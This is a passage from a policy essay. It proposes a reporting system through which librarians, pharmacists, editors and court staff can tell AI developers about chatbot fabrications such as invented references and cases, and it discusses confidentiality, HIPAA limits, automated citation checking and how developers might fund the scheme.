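**Notice to the developer.** The intake sends the developer the whole group at the end of the month, with the prompts, answers and dates. It would send a report of a wrong dose the same day. It asks the developer whether it can reproduce the errors, which version produced them and what it intends to change. SAFE's deadlines of 30 days for a first answer and 90 days for an update would be reasonable here. Other developers should get a version of the notice without the conversations. As Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, a flaw in one AI system often exists in others.

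A working structure would need to tell reporters what came of their reports. Suppose a librarian reports an error in a chatbot's answer to a student, and the developer finds that the free version wasn't running searches for such requests and changes that. Intake staff would email the librarian, who could tell the student. NASA's aviation safety reporting system can't send such an email, because it returns the part of the form with the reporter's details and keeps no copy. That protects pilots from punishment, but a librarian gains little from it and would probably prefer to hear what happened. Intake staff could delete the librarian's address once they close the case.

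The librarian may also be wrong. If they later find the article under a different title, they send a correction with the same report number, and the intake removes the case from the group and tells the developer.

### Confidential patrons, patients and manuscripts

Librarians keep patrons' reading and requests confidential, and most American states have laws that protect library records. A report doesn't need the patron's name, but leaving it out may not hide who the patron is. If a small town's library reports a request about one local family's history, other residents may be able to tell who made it. The intake could publish only the region and month, and the library should get the patron's permission before sending any part of a conversation. Sidhu and colleagues recommend informed consent or rigorous anonymisation when monitoring uses people's data. They warn that people can sometimes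 be identified even from anonymised data, and that removing details makes an error harder to trace.

That conflict is worse in pharmacies. The US health privacy rule, HIPAA, lets a pharmacy share a record without the patient's permission if the pharmacy removes 18 kinds of identifier, including any date connected with the patient that is more precise than a year. The day a patient consulted a chatbot would probably count, but the developer needs it to work out which version answered. The pharmacist can ask the patient for permission to share the date. HIPAA also allows a qualified expert to certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small, so an intake could pay an expert to approve a standard set of fields.

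Pharmacists may worry about lawsuits as well. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit couldn't obtain the reports.

Editors and reviewers have to keep unpublished manuscripts confidential, but an invented reference can reveal a manuscript's topic, because chatbots tend to produce titles that fit the topic closely. An editor could wait until the journal has published or rejected the paper, then send only the reference and the broad field. The editor would also have to ask the author which AI tool was involved.

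Court orders are mostly public, so anyone can report an invented case and attach the order, but leaving the lawyer's name out of the report does little to hide it when the order includes it. The lawyer's conversation with the chatbot may include confidential information about a client. Law clerks have to keep the judge's internal work confidential, so if a clerk finds an invented case and the judge decides not to mention it, the clerk can't report it without the judge's permission.

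Public records make grouping easier. UNC Law Library notes that Westlaw has added a heading for lawyers' use of AI to its subject index, and that Westlaw's editors had placed 54 summaries of legal points under it by June 2026. The heading helps lawyers find rulings about misconduct, but it doesn't sort the errors by AI system.

### Don't developers already know?

A law librarian at the University of North Carolina who has followed the court cases since *Mata* doesn't think they reveal any previously unknown failure in AI systems. The librarian concludes in a UNC Law Library post that "we know the risks, and these are them."

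For invented court cases, Charlotin's database already lists more than 2,000 decisions. Another decision that mentions ChatGPT but gives neither the prompt nor the version would likely give OpenAI almost nothing to work with. The same is probably true of most reports of nonexistent journal articles.

A developer can know that its models fabricate without knowing where they do it most, or whether the latest update made it worse. Reports can also reveal errors that nobody expected, like the unexplained drugs that a pharmacist noticed on two patients' medication lists. The librarian finds it chilling that the cases include only people who got caught, so even a familiar failure may be much more common than the records suggest.

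Once the office receiving reports had a few hundred reports of ordinary false references from one product, it could ask for only a count of new ones and keep the full form for errors that were unusual or had hurt someone.

### Would software do better?

A developer can look up every reference in an index before showing it to the user. This would prevent errors across millions of answers, while an intake could only count them. Researchers can audit published papers on a similar scale, as Zhao and colleagues did. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5 found every nonexistent citation.

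Planned tests can also expose problems that users are slow to report. Gailmard and colleagues mention legal research tools that hallucinated at high rates despite claims that they were "hallucination-free". UNC Law Library gives the rates as 17–33%, from a study published in 2025 that found the errors without waiting for a judge to catch them.

Large indexes exist for journal articles and American court cases, so software should do most of the checking there. Money for preventing fabricated references would be better spent on that software than on an intake for reports.

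Software is much less useful where there is no complete index, as in archives, or where the answer depends on the person. For example, an automatic check that the drug existed would have approved the mistaken procarbazine order. Outsiders also cannot verify how well software works when it runs inside one company's product, whereas a panel of libraries could measure whether they were receiving fewer false references.

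### Who should pay?

Librarians already spend time searching for articles that chatbots invented. Asking them to write reports as well would add unpaid work, mostly for the benefit of the companies that sell the chatbots. Wei and Heim note that the burden of filing reports discourages people from reporting.

At $50 an hour, the 250 hours for a panel of 50 libraries would cost $12,500 a year. Designing the sample, training the staff and analysing the results would cost far more. The total would be small for a large AI company but much harder for a public library to fund.

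Developers could fund the reporting system without running it, just as the FAA funds the aviation safety reporting system that NASA runs. A compulsory levy would be safer than donations, because a company could stop donating after an embarrassing result. The money should pay for the panel's hours and the intake staff. Reports would probably have to remain unpaid, since paying for each one would encourage people to prompt chatbots for false references and send them in.

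Developers would also have to answer the notices. Railway companies left their reporting system because they thought it achieved nothing, and librarians would have even less reason to stay, since reporting isn't part of their job. If developers don't answer, librarians would do better to spend the five minutes helping the student find a real article.
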